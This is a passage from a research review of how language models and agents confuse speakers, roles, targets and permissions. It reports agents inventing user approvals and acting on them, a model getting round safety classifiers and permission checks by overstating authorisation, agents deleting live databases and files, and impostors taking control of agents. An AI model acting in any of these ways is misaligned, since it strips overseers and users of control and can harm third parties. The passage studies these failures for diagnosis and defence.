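CausalToM can detect a misbinding when the question is about a character's own container. If Bob's bottle contains beer but a model says he believes it contains coffee, the model isn't reporting what is in the bottle. It has used the wrong drink, although it may have confused the containers rather than the people. A question about the other character's container is less useful, because a model that says Carla believes Bob's bottle contains beer may have given her Bob's belief, assumed that she was watching, or reported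 what is in the bottle.

Adding a third location to the Sally-Anne story would make it more informative. Suppose that after Anne leaves too, the cat knocks the marble out of the box and it rolls under the sofa. If a model says Sally will look in the box, it has probably attributed Anne's belief to Sally or assumed that Sally saw Anne move the marble. If it says "under the sofa", it has probably reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is. A second version could state both women's beliefs outright. If the model still answers "the box", a wrong inference about what Sally saw can't explain the error, and the most likely explanation is that the model attributed Anne's belief to Sally.

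## Can a model tell its own words from those of others?

A message has an author, just as a belief has a holder. A chat window shows each message in its own box, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. The harness builds this sequence by joining the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the output of its tools.

The only explicit sign of where one source stops and another starts is the *message role*, a label such as "system", "user", "assistant" or "tool". *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that Llama 3 uses. Each message starts with a header, which consists of the role's name between two special tokens. The text follows, and another special token ends the turn. Special tokens are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose, and a well-built harness prevents anyone from producing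 them by typing.

The role label appears only once, at the start of the message. In "delete the old files", the token "delete" starts with the same vector under a user header as under a tool header. To identify who is asking, the model has to use attention to carry the role from the header to the words, much as it has to link Thailand to Bob. The role doesn't always identify the sender, because Ana's and Ben's messages may both be labeled "user".

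A language model produces a reply one token at a time, and each token is added to the sequence it reads. At a given place in the context, a standard transformer computes the same vectors for a sentence whether it has just written the sentence or the surrounding software has inserted it. If someone later asks who wrote the sentence, the model can go only by the label and the text itself.

### Shortcuts for telling who is speaking

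Developers train models to give system instructions more weight than user messages. Wang and colleagues tested whether this teaches a model to use the role labels that distinguish the two. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in this way and gave it system prompts with a restriction, for example that a financial assistant must not recommend specific investments. Then they added a sentence lifting the restriction to either the system prompt or the user's message. Only the system prompt has the authority to lift it. Before the training, the model refused 74% of the time when the sentence was in the system prompt and 100% of the time when it was in the user's message. Afterwards, it refused more than 99% of the time in both cases. It seems to have learned to react to the sentence regardless of where it appeared.

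For their main experiments, they trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system prompt sets a task and the user's text is only the input to that task. Suppose the task is to sort questions into facts, opinions and hypotheticals, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The right response is "Hypothetical", but a model that treats the text as an instruction will speculate about immortality.

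The trained model did much better than before, but it had learned a shortcut. It followed the kinds of task it had seen in system prompts during training, whether they were labelled as system or user text. When the researchers swapped the system's text with the user's, the model's output stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its scores on the two hardest test sets, which are designed to draw the model away from its task. One score rose from 33% to 96% and the other from 33% to 72%.

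The retrained model had learned a different shortcut, which was to treat whatever stood closest to the start of the text as the system's words. In one test it was told to check whether the user's text contained a password, and it was always right when this instruction came first. Accuracy fell below 50% when a general sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the instruction, but putting such sentences after it did much less harm. Blank filler tokens also weakened the instruction's effect, as did changing only the position numbers the model uses for its tokens.

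This is unlike the binding of people to countries in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, where moving the vectors to different positions barely changed the answers. A model can evidently use position-independent tags for the people in a story and still identify speakers by where their words appear.

Wang and colleagues think these shortcuts arise because the headers are too weak a signal. They tried training the header tokens themselves, which barely helped. They propose marking every token by changing the position numbers. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally gets k + 1, but their method gives it k + 1 + d, where d is a fixed gap. The order within each part stays the same. With d = 512 and a system prompt that ends at position 8, the user's text starts at 521 instead of 9.

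With the original training data, this raised Llama's score on one of the hardest test sets from 33% to 62%, but on the other only from 33% to 37%. Its score on an easier set rose from 86% to 94%, and on another it fell from 90% to 85%. On the two hardest sets, Gemma 2 9B improved from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. The gap also made both models less sensitive to sentences placed before the instruction and had little effect on ordinary tasks.

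The exchanged examples worked better than the gap on the first shortcut. Wang and colleagues argue for the gap on the grounds that each new batch of examples removes only a shortcut that somebody has already found. But they tested the gap only on prompts with one system part followed by one user part. A real conversation goes back and forth many times, and a single gap can't mark every change of speaker. They also mention other researchers' proposal to add a code for the role to every token's vector, which would work more like a binding tag.

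Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking can depend more on a text's style than on its label.

### Instructions that the user never gave

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst typos or errors (Dwyer, 2026, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*). Claude found five and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again.

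In a second case, Claude was looking for cheap flights and asked whether it should search again for the missing routes. Writing as if it were Dwyer, it then replied "That's enough, thanks!" and said he would check the remaining routes himself. Dwyer had been letting the agent run without asking for permission, so it could act on instructions it had invented.

Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, reports in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that the agent wrote messages beginning with "Human:" while monitoring training runs in a loop with no person taking part. The messages appeared between checks. Some contained requests to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

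*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects more cases. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and then insisted the user had asked for it. In another, it asked whether it should commit its progress and then treated its own question as approval.

In these cases, the agent writes something in the user's voice and then treats it as the user's own words. The first mistake is a generation error. Only the second can be a misbinding, depending on which label the words had when the model read them again.

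### The harness or the model?

Dwyer first blamed the harness, which he thought was somehow labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. That would explain why Claude was so sure that he had written them. If so, the model bound the words to the speaker named in its context, and the label was wrong, as it was with Ana's unlocked laptop.

Harnesses sometimes put text under the wrong label. RYSH233 (2026), in the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, reported that the agent in Cursor, another coding tool, had offered options and then acted on a reply in Chinese, "I choose B", that the user had never sent. Cursor's staff confirmed that the software sometimes added a message about an interrupted response, with a request to continue, even when the response was complete. MikePendo, in *Cursor Responds to Ghost Messages Which Were Never Sent*, found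 such errors with four models, including Cursor's own Composer 2. This also suggests a fault in the software the models share.

Some software sends its own notices as user messages even when it is working correctly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it announced that developers could insert system messages mid-conversation, so that a change of permissions, for example, no longer had to go through a user turn.

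The other explanation is that the model writes the user's turn itself. Language models learn to predict all kinds of text, including both sides of a conversation. Normally the model ends its reply with the end-of-turn token, and the harness stops it there. If it instead writes "Human" and a colon as ordinary text, the harness doesn't stop it, and the invented message becomes part of its own reply. The context still labels that reply "assistant", so a model that then attributes the message to the user has made a true misbinding.

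Young's cases fit this explanation well. So does the second fault that Cursor's staff confirmed in the same thread. The model copied the tags that the harness puts around user messages into its own output, where they could look like a real message. The model may also invent input when input it would normally receive is missing. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) cites a bug report in which the model made up tool output, and even a user instruction, after part of a batch of tool calls was cancelled or seemed empty. In an older Cursor thread, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Max and thinking, started hallucinating*, a user reports that the model kept inventing replies and answering them until the user pressed "Stop".

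Many of the invented messages also answer a question the agent had just asked, such as whether to search again, whether to commit, or which option to take. In a transcript, the user's answer is the most likely text to follow such a question, so a model that failed to stop after the question would be expected to write that answer itself.

Dwyer later became less sure that the harness caused the errors, because people reported similar ones with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. He also noted that the errors seemed to appear when a conversation approached the limit of the context window. Bindings get weaker in very long texts, but a harness may also start shortening the conversation near the limit, which gives it more chances to mislabel something.

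Anthropic has at least acknowledged the problem. By July 2026, its release notes for Claude Code listed a change to the notices that the agent gets when a background task finishes. The notices now make clear that no person has written anything, so that the agent doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The wording suggests that approvals were being invented inside the conversation and that a software notice could help the agent mistake them for real ones. The release notes don't establish what happened to Dwyer.

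Both explanations are probably right for some cases, and Cursor's staff confirmed both faults in a single incident. To settle a particular case, an investigator would need the exact token sequence that the model received, which a screenshot of the conversation doesn't show. If "Please deploy" appeared under the user label, the harness was at fault. If it appeared under the assistant label and the model still credited it to Dwyer, the model misbound it. The investigator could then replay the sequence with only the label changed and ask the model who wrote the sentence. If the model gives the same answer under both labels, it isn't using the label to decide.

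One reader of Young's report raised the more worrying possibility that a model could invent a user's permission to skip a failing test, for example, so that cheating no longer conflicted with obeying. This is speculation, and most of the invented messages in these reports approved ordinary steps that the agent had just proposed.

It is hard to say how common these errors are in newer models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely to "hallucinate inputs" than its predecessors. In monitored internal use, the model also worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with those in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Both findings cover more than the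 error Dwyer describes, since invented inputs can include files or tool results, and a model can exaggerate a real permission without inventing a message.

### Agents that take over their partner's role

An agent can also lose track of which side of a conversation it is on. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in conversations between two agents with different goals. In the hotel scenario, a customer agent tried to book a room within its client's budget, while a hotel agent tried to earn as much as possible. The other scenarios involved buying a car and ordering industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions and tools and saw only the messages the other sent.

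*Echoing* occurs when an agent abandons its role and talks or acts like its partner. In one conversation, a hotel's agent confirmed a reservation for "Mr. Smith". The customer's agent, which was supposed to be acting for Mr. Smith, sent back almost the same confirmation, adding "we look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel". In another, a car dealer's agent offered to add a backup camera for $500. The customer's agent replied that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted.

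The study paired 22 customer models or settings with three seller models, giving 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o read the completed conversations and judged whether an agent had abandoned its role. Customer agents did so more often than sellers, and the rate varied from about 5% to 70% depending on the model and the scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was between 64% and 73% in all three scenarios, while GPT-5's was between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o itself abandoned its role in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply orders. Size can't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, had a rate of only 11.5%.

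The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 conversations, but when several models judged the same sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of it and GPT-4.1 in 46%. All the customer models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

Reasoning helped very little. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Clearer instructions weren't enough either. The models most prone to echoing kept doing it even when the prompt stated that the customer agent represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue.

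On average, echoing began at turn 7.6. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed least often, but when they did, they started earlier, around the third or fourth turn. Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed only conversations that ended in a completed deal, 93% of the total, so checking just whether the agents reached a deal would have missed all of these failures.

In medical consultations between a doctor agent and a patient agent, most models echoed much less or not at all. Gemini 2.5 models echoed in 15 to 18% of cases, with patients interpreting their own blood sugar as a doctor would. Llama 3.1 8B instead echoed more, in 30% of cases. The researchers suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient usually keeps the agents in their roles.

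The most successful remedy required each agent to fill in two fields at every turn, one stating its role and one containing its message. The software passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% with this format. But the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not Gemini, which had some of the highest rates, so the fall was smaller than a comparison with 70% would suggest.

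In another attempt, the software added a reminder of the agent's identity to one of the agent's own earlier messages every few turns. This backfired when the agents began to copy the reminders into their replies. One agent signed off as a hotel clerk would, just above a line stating that it was a customer agent.

### Misbinding or drift?

Echoing could be a binding failure, in which the agent attaches the seller's role or goals to itself. It could also be gradual drift, in which the agent still represents its role correctly but picks up its partner's way of talking. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't examine any model's activations, so the evidence comes from what the agents wrote.

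Some of it looks like misbinding. The customer agent that offered to include the camera did more than repeat the dealer's phrases, because it made an offer that only the dealer could make. In another example, a Gemini 2.5 Pro customer agent wrote in its reasoning that "the user" wanted Wi-Fi and a king bed, and that it would report back to "the user". The wishes were its client's, but it was about to write to the hotel. In a typical chat format, the other agent's messages arrive under the user label. If that happened here, the label covered both the client and the hotel, and the agent could easily end up serving the hotel as if it were the client.

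Other evidence favours drift. The customer agent in the Mr. Smith example repeated a message it had just read. An o3 agent wrote "As a customer agent" in its reasoning and then produced a supplier's proposal with prices and delivery terms, so it had the right role available but didn't act on it. The late onset fits both explanations, because a longer conversation contains more of the partner's language to imitate and also puts more text between the agent and its original instructions, which could weaken the binding. The two-field format doesn't distinguish between them either, because stating the role could restore a lost binding or steer the next sentence towards a customer's style.

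Another possibility is that these agents fall back on the role they learned in training. Developers mostly train chat models to serve people, so a model playing a customer may start to sound like an assistant whoever its partner is. This would explain why customers echoed more often than sellers, but not why some sellers took on the customer's role.

To separate these explanations, researchers could stop a conversation just after the agent echoes and ask a copy of it whose budget is $150, who is paying for the room, and who offered the late checkout. An agent with a misbinding should assign some of these to the wrong side, while an agent that has only drifted should answer correctly but keep talking like a clerk. Because the questions might prompt the agent to work out its role again, researchers could also check for the role with a linear probe trained on conversations without echoing. They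 could then patch the role representation from an early turn into a late one to test whether losing the role caused the behaviour.

Changing the partner's writing style would also help. Suppose the hotel agent writes terse notes with no pleasantries. An agent that drifts towards its partner's style should become terse, while one that falls back on its training should still offer further assistance. If the agent keeps its own style but starts arguing for a higher room price, it has probably mistaken the hotel's goal for its own.

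## What happens when an agent acts on the wrong person or object?

When a chatbot confuses two people, it gives a wrong answer, and the user may notice before any harm is done. By the time anyone notices an agent's mistake, it may have sent the email or deleted the file. A *wrong-entity action* is an action of the right kind on the wrong person or object. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, define it with a formula. For an action a,

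failure(a) = 1[t(a) = t* ∧ ê(a) ≠ e*],

where t(a) is the tool the agent used, t* is the correct tool, ê(a) is the entity it acted on, and e* is the entity the user meant. The expression equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "email Alex about the launch". The address book contains Alex Chen from the launch team and Alex Kumar from customer success. The user means Chen, but the agent emails Kumar. The agent would still get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the choice of tool, because email was the right tool. Checking that the command is valid wouldn't catch the error either, since Kumar's address is real.

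### Sixty tasks with confusable targets

To measure such errors, Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Most included other entities that the agent could mistake for the right one. Five models from the Amazon Nova, Claude and Llama families did every task with six methods, for 300 runs per method. In four methods, the agent had to act directly after receiving a plain prompt, one of two kinds of filtered tool list, or a list of candidate entities. The other two let it hold back and ask.

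No agent chose a wrong tool in any of the 1,800 runs, but with the four direct methods, 24 to 26% of runs ended in an action on the wrong entity. Giving the agent a list of candidates left the rate at 26%, the same as with the plain prompt.

The errors came from only a few types of task. The table shows the results for the plain prompt. The paper reports percentages for each type, and the numbers of runs can be calculated from those percentages and the totals.

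| What could cause confusion | Runs | Wrong-entity actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicates | 170 | 0 |
| Shared names, within one system or across several | 65 | 13 |
| Dates and recurring events | 40 | 40 |
| Neither the request nor the records settle which entity is meant | 25 | 25 |

If similar entities interfered with each other in these models, near-duplicates should have caused trouble, but they caused none.

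### A gate before the action

The two cautious methods put a gate between choosing a tool and using it. For "email Alex about the launch", it works like this:

1. The agent proposes to send an email, which requires a person as the recipient.
2. It finds every plausible Alex and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how well that person fits the request.
3. It accepts the best candidate only if the score is above a threshold τ and beats the second-best score by more than a margin δ.
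4. If the candidate passes, the agent sends the email. If not, it asks the user.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 0.7, δ is 0.2, Chen scores 0.8 and Kumar scores 0.7. Chen clears the threshold, but his lead of 0.1 is smaller than δ, so the agent asks whether the user means the Alex on the launch team or the one in customer success. The reply raises Chen's score to 0.95 and lowers Kumar's to 0.05, and the agent sends the email. In the experiment, the gate consisted of prompts that told the model to compare the candidates, without separately calibrated scores.

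Both versions of the gate eliminated wrong-entity actions, but they also reduced the share of runs that agents completed, from 74% with the plain prompt to 32% with the basic gate and 26% with a stricter version that also required agents to record evidence for each choice. Even excluding the 25 runs where asking was the only safe response, agents completed only 95 of 275 runs with the basic gate, compared with 222 with the plain prompt.

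Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked an unnecessary question, but they counted such questions only on tasks with no confusable entities. With the plain prompt, agents made no mistakes in the 170 runs in the first row of their table. The gate completed only 95 runs in total, so it must have withheld action in at least 75 of those 170.

A gate of this kind also depends on the model giving low scores to wrong matches. If the model gives the wrong Alex a score of 0.95, the email still goes to that Alex.

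### How many of these errors are binding failures?

In the last row of the table, the agents could not know which entity the user meant. For example, one request was to delete an old launch plan when there were several. The direct methods required an action, so the agents had to guess, and the experiment counted every guess as an error. These guesses account for 25 of the 78 errors with the plain prompt. The other 53, or 68%, came from tasks that the researchers considered resolvable.

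Forty of those 53 errors involved dates. Typically, the agent used the right tool to reschedule a meeting but moved an internal launch meeting instead of the intended launch event. All five models failed every one of these tasks. They may share a weakness with dates, but the requests may also have been less clear than the researchers thought. Without these tasks, 13 errors remain, 17% of the total.

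An email to the wrong Alex isn't necessarily a misbinding. The agent may have misbound "launch team" to Kumar, or it may have known that Chen is on the launch team and wrongly inferred that the user wanted Kumar. Asking the agent which Alex works on the launch would help distinguish the two, but the experiment scored only the actions. The objection about guessing doesn't apply to between 17 and 68% of the errors, but we can't calculate from the paper how many of those were misbindings.

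Models also guess what a user means even when they don't have to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognized that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly instead of asking for clarification.

### When the other record is out of sight

An agent can ask which customer is meant only if it knows that there are two. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied what agents could see. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations matched. The search tool either listed both, showed one along with a count of two, or showed one with no sign of the other.

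Across 36 models, agents cancelled a reservation or took a similar irreversible step in 20% of runs when they saw both records, and in 54% when they saw only one record and a count of the records. Most models could report the count when asked about it separately. Many acted even though the count should have stopped them, which is guessing rather than misbinding. Adding a line to the prompt that limited agents to what the user had authorized reduced the rate from 54% to 9%.

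Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models never made this mistake. When they saw a count of two, they always opened the second record and then didn't act. But when nothing indicated a second record, they acted in 93 to 100% of runs. No model could have done better without asking about every request, because the search result looked the same as if there were only one reservation.

Zhao and colleagues then tested this in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In the original shop tasks, no two customers share a name and postcode. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks. The shop's lookup tool returns only the first match. When the added customer came first in the database, 13 older models changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest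 models did so in about a fifth. No model did so when the added customer came second.

The order of two database entries determined whether these agents harmed the wrong person. Their context lacked the fact that would have prevented the harm, so these errors are not binding failures, although a binding failure could harm the customer in the same way.

Averaged over both orders, wrong-account changes fell from 13% to 4% of conversations when a tool returned both customers and the user could give a street address if asked. However, the agents revealed the other customer's personal data in 30% of conversations. A third tool withheld both accounts until the user gave a street that matched one of them. This ruled out wrong-account changes, and agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The check avoided the large drop in task completion caused by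 Suresh Babu and Indukuri's gate, at least with honest users who know their address.

### Losing the target partway through

The best evidence for real misbinding in agents comes from tasks with several steps. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as finding the customer-facing meeting among four called "Weekly Sync", adding a note to it, and then rescheduling "that meeting". Only the first instruction identified the meeting. Before each step, the agent received a record of its earlier steps, including the identifier of the entity it had chosen.

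In 18% of the tasks where the agent first acted on the right entity, it later acted on a different one. In tasks with at least three actions, the error rate rose from 3% for the first two to 28% for the third. The right target was in the context and the agent had already used it, so missing information can't explain these errors. The researchers designed the tasks to cause such errors, for example by introducing a record with the same name and more detailed information halfway through. They note that capable models rarely chose the wrong entity when these tasks were run without interference.

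Locking in the first choice stopped the drift but made an initial mistake much worse. When the researchers planted a wrong entity at the start, the lock raised the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746. For Claude Opus 4.5, the number rose from 52 to 442. In one example, an agent that starts with the account of Northwind Labs instead of Northwind Global puts a note on the wrong account, changes its renewal date, and emails a summary to its owner, Sam, instead of to Dana. Each later step is consistent with the first, so nothing alerts the agent to the mistake.

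Having a small, cheap model reread the original request before each action reduced wrong actions from 907 to 189 but increased unnecessary questions from 743 to 2,056.

### What agent benchmarks count

Larger benchmarks could show how common wrong-entity actions are when nobody is trying to cause them, but most don't count them separately. *τ-bench* reports that 55% of 36 failures by GPT-4o involved either a wrong argument (a wrong value in a tool call) or wrong information given to the user. In its example of a wrong argument, the agent fails to work out which lamp fits a customer's request for a less bright one that runs on mains power. GPT-4o also made about one call for every two tasks with an identifier that didn't exist, which is an error but doesn't involve another customer's identifier.

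Later versions have the same problem. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), where the simulated customers have emotions, wrong arguments make up 12.9% of faults, and a wrong date would count the same as a wrong customer. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tasks to Southeast Asian languages, also uses one label for all incorrect values. *TOBench* (2026) has a category for wrong targets, such as editing the wrong worksheet, but that category also includes broken links and nonexistent image files.

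The strongest evidence that newer models have largely overcome these errors comes from WorkBench, a set of 690 office tasks. In an example from the original *WorkBench* (2024), the agent should forward some emails to Fatima's work address, but sends them to "fatima@example.com", which it made up. Styles and Miller (2026) report in *WorkBench Revisited* that the best current models have almost stopped sending information to wrong addresses and no longer update the wrong calendar event. GPT-4 made unintended harmful changes of any kind in 26% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5 made them in 1.9%. The rate is still high for weaker models, such as 44% for Mistral Small 4.

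The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Even so, a fall this large suggests that strong models rarely pick the wrong target when the records clearly identify the right one. One remaining error resembles the hidden customer case. Many of WorkBench's search tools return at most five results, and a model sometimes treats those five as the complete list.

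### Mistakes outside the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI tested its browser agent Operator on 100 everyday tasks without its safeguards. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent made 13 mistakes, five of them severe or hard to reverse. In one, it emailed the wrong person, and in another, it ordered the wrong food. Having the agent ask for confirmation before important actions reduced the risk by about 90%.

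The best-known incidents since then involve much larger losses, but none is a clear misbinding. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* quotes a statement in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. If that account is right, the agent made a false assumption about what the command would affect.

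In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes this to a Windows directory junction, a folder that actually points to another location. An agent can distinguish the copy from the original in its context and still delete the original through such a link. That November, according to Cross, a law professor asked Claude to renumber pages and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox. Deleting was the wrong kind of action whichever files he had in mind, so this case does not fit the pattern of the right action applied to the wrong object.

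Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an employee who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Cancelling a job was the right action, but the agent guessed which one, and it could have belonged to someone else.

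## What happens when permissions are attached to the wrong party?

Before an agent acts on Ben's request to delete the old files, it has to answer three questions:

1. Who is asking? The message comes from Ben.
2. What may that person do? Ben may read the project files but not delete them.
3. Do the rules allow the action here and now? Even Ana, who may delete files, should perhaps wait until the backup has finished.

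The agent can go wrong at each step. It may trust a name that nobody has verified. It may know that Ben is asking but attribute Ana's permission to him, which is a misbinding. Or it may know that Ben is not allowed to delete the files and delete them anyway.

The third question gets harder when one agent passes work to another. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, relies on the principle that delegation may copy or narrow a user's permission but never widen it. If Ana asks only for a list of files to delete, the agent that compiles the list can pass it to a second agent, but neither may delete anything until she approves.

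### When the name is false

An agent can match every permission to the right name and still obey the wrong person. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that agents in a live trial accepted an impostor as their owner and followed the impostor's orders.

If Ben changes his display name to "Ana", the agent can match Ana's name to her permission correctly and still obey Ben. This is mainly a failure of verification, as it was when Ben typed on Ana's unlocked laptop, and better binding would only make the agent obey him more reliably. The agent needs evidence from outside the conversation about who is typing, such as a login that the harness checks.

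Binding would matter if the context also showed Ben's account number, because the agent could then have connected the message to him. It also matters when a model attributes its own words to the user even though those words are correctly labeled.

### Several people in one user role

To answer the second question, the model has to keep people apart, and current chat formats don't make this easy. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, compare three formats:

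| Format | Roles in the conversation |
|---|---|
| Single user | system, user, assistant |
| Several users in one role | system, user (containing the words of both Ana and Ben), assistant |
| Native multi-user | system, Ana, Ben, assistant |

Developers mostly train models on the first format. The later stages of training usually reduce people's preferences to a single score for each response, so the model gets little practice at weighing one user's wishes against another's. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues used had only one user role, so they had to put everyone's messages in it. Only the written names then separate Ana's words from Ben's. Unless the harness prevents it, Ben could approve his own request by typing a line that begins with Ana's name.

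Separate roles would close that loophole if the harness assigned them after a login. They might not be enough to make the model tell people apart, because models can learn to rely on a text's position rather than its role label. Yang and colleagues recommend research on native formats but could not test one.

### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark with three scenarios.

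In the first, users with different levels of authority send requests at the same time. A chief executive might want to stop work on a new model while an engineer wants to continue. The person with more authority wins a conflict, and the model should satisfy all compatible requests. In 304 cases, the model only has to choose which requests to accept. Its score is

F₁ = 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|),

where A is the set of requests it accepted and V is the set it should have accepted. If it should accept four requests, and accepts three of them plus one that it should refuse, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Another 1,298 cases test how well the model carries out the instructions, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

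In the second scenario, the model must keep a secret from everyone except the people listed in its prompt. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized users who don't get the secret, and the utility score is the share of authorized users who do. The 216 cases are divided equally among four versions. In three of these, unauthorized users try to get the secret by falsely claiming authorization, applying pressure or playing a role.

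In the third, the model schedules a meeting that suits everyone who has to attend. People state their availability at the start in half of the 216 cases, and the model has to ask for some of it in the rest.

The table shows scores for seven of the models, out of 100.

| Model | Choosing requests (F₁) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
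| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best average of the 26 models but still failed to arrange a fifth of the meetings. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a secret, partly because it withheld secrets from about 40% of the people who had a right to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared secrets more readily, both with people who had a right to them and with people who didn't.

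Conflicts between users made the models worse at carrying out instructions. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3. The drop was much larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 86% to 62%.

### Speaker labels, group size and longer conversations

Yang and colleagues marked the speaker with a phrase like "Ben says", a name and a colon, or XML tags around the message. The format affected privacy and utility much less than the choice of model did.

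The format may matter more for some models. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, ran the secrets task on a DeepSeek model and reported results for each format. Averaged over the four versions of the task, the model's privacy score was about 88% with colons, 94% with "says" and 95% with XML tags. Each average covers only 72 cases, so the gap could be due to chance.

Meetings became harder to arrange as the group grew from two people to 20. A time that suits 20 people is harder to find even for someone who never mixes up their calendars, so this result doesn't show that the models confused people more often.

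Many models protected privacy less well in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% after ten. In a closer analysis of five models, four leaked more by the end, but all five also served more authorized users. That looks more like a growing tendency to share than confusion between two people.

### How much of this is misbinding?

Yang and colleagues name "authority/constraint binding" as one of four recurring failures. They count 121 such failures in 368 conflict cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95 for GPT-5.2 and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the category includes every case where the model didn't carry out an instruction from a user with top authority, so it would also include a model that correctly identified whose instruction to follow but wrote 120 words when asked for 100.

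One control experiment removed everyone except a user with top authority, so the model had nobody else to confuse that person with. Accuracy rose from 60% to 71% for Qwen3-30B and from 50% to 56% for GPT-4o-mini, so the other users' requests had caused some of the errors. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell from 74% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so confusion between users can't explain most of these two models' errors.

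Another control gave the highest authority to the most junior person, often an intern, and told the model to ignore job titles. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70% to 64%. It seems to have relied partly on what titles usually imply, even though each person's authority level was in its context. This comes close to a misbinding, though the cause would be the model's expectations about managers and interns rather than confusion between two similar people.

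For the secrets task, the researchers reran the same conversations with only one person speaking.

| Model | Privacy, others present | Privacy, alone | Utility, others present | Utility, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

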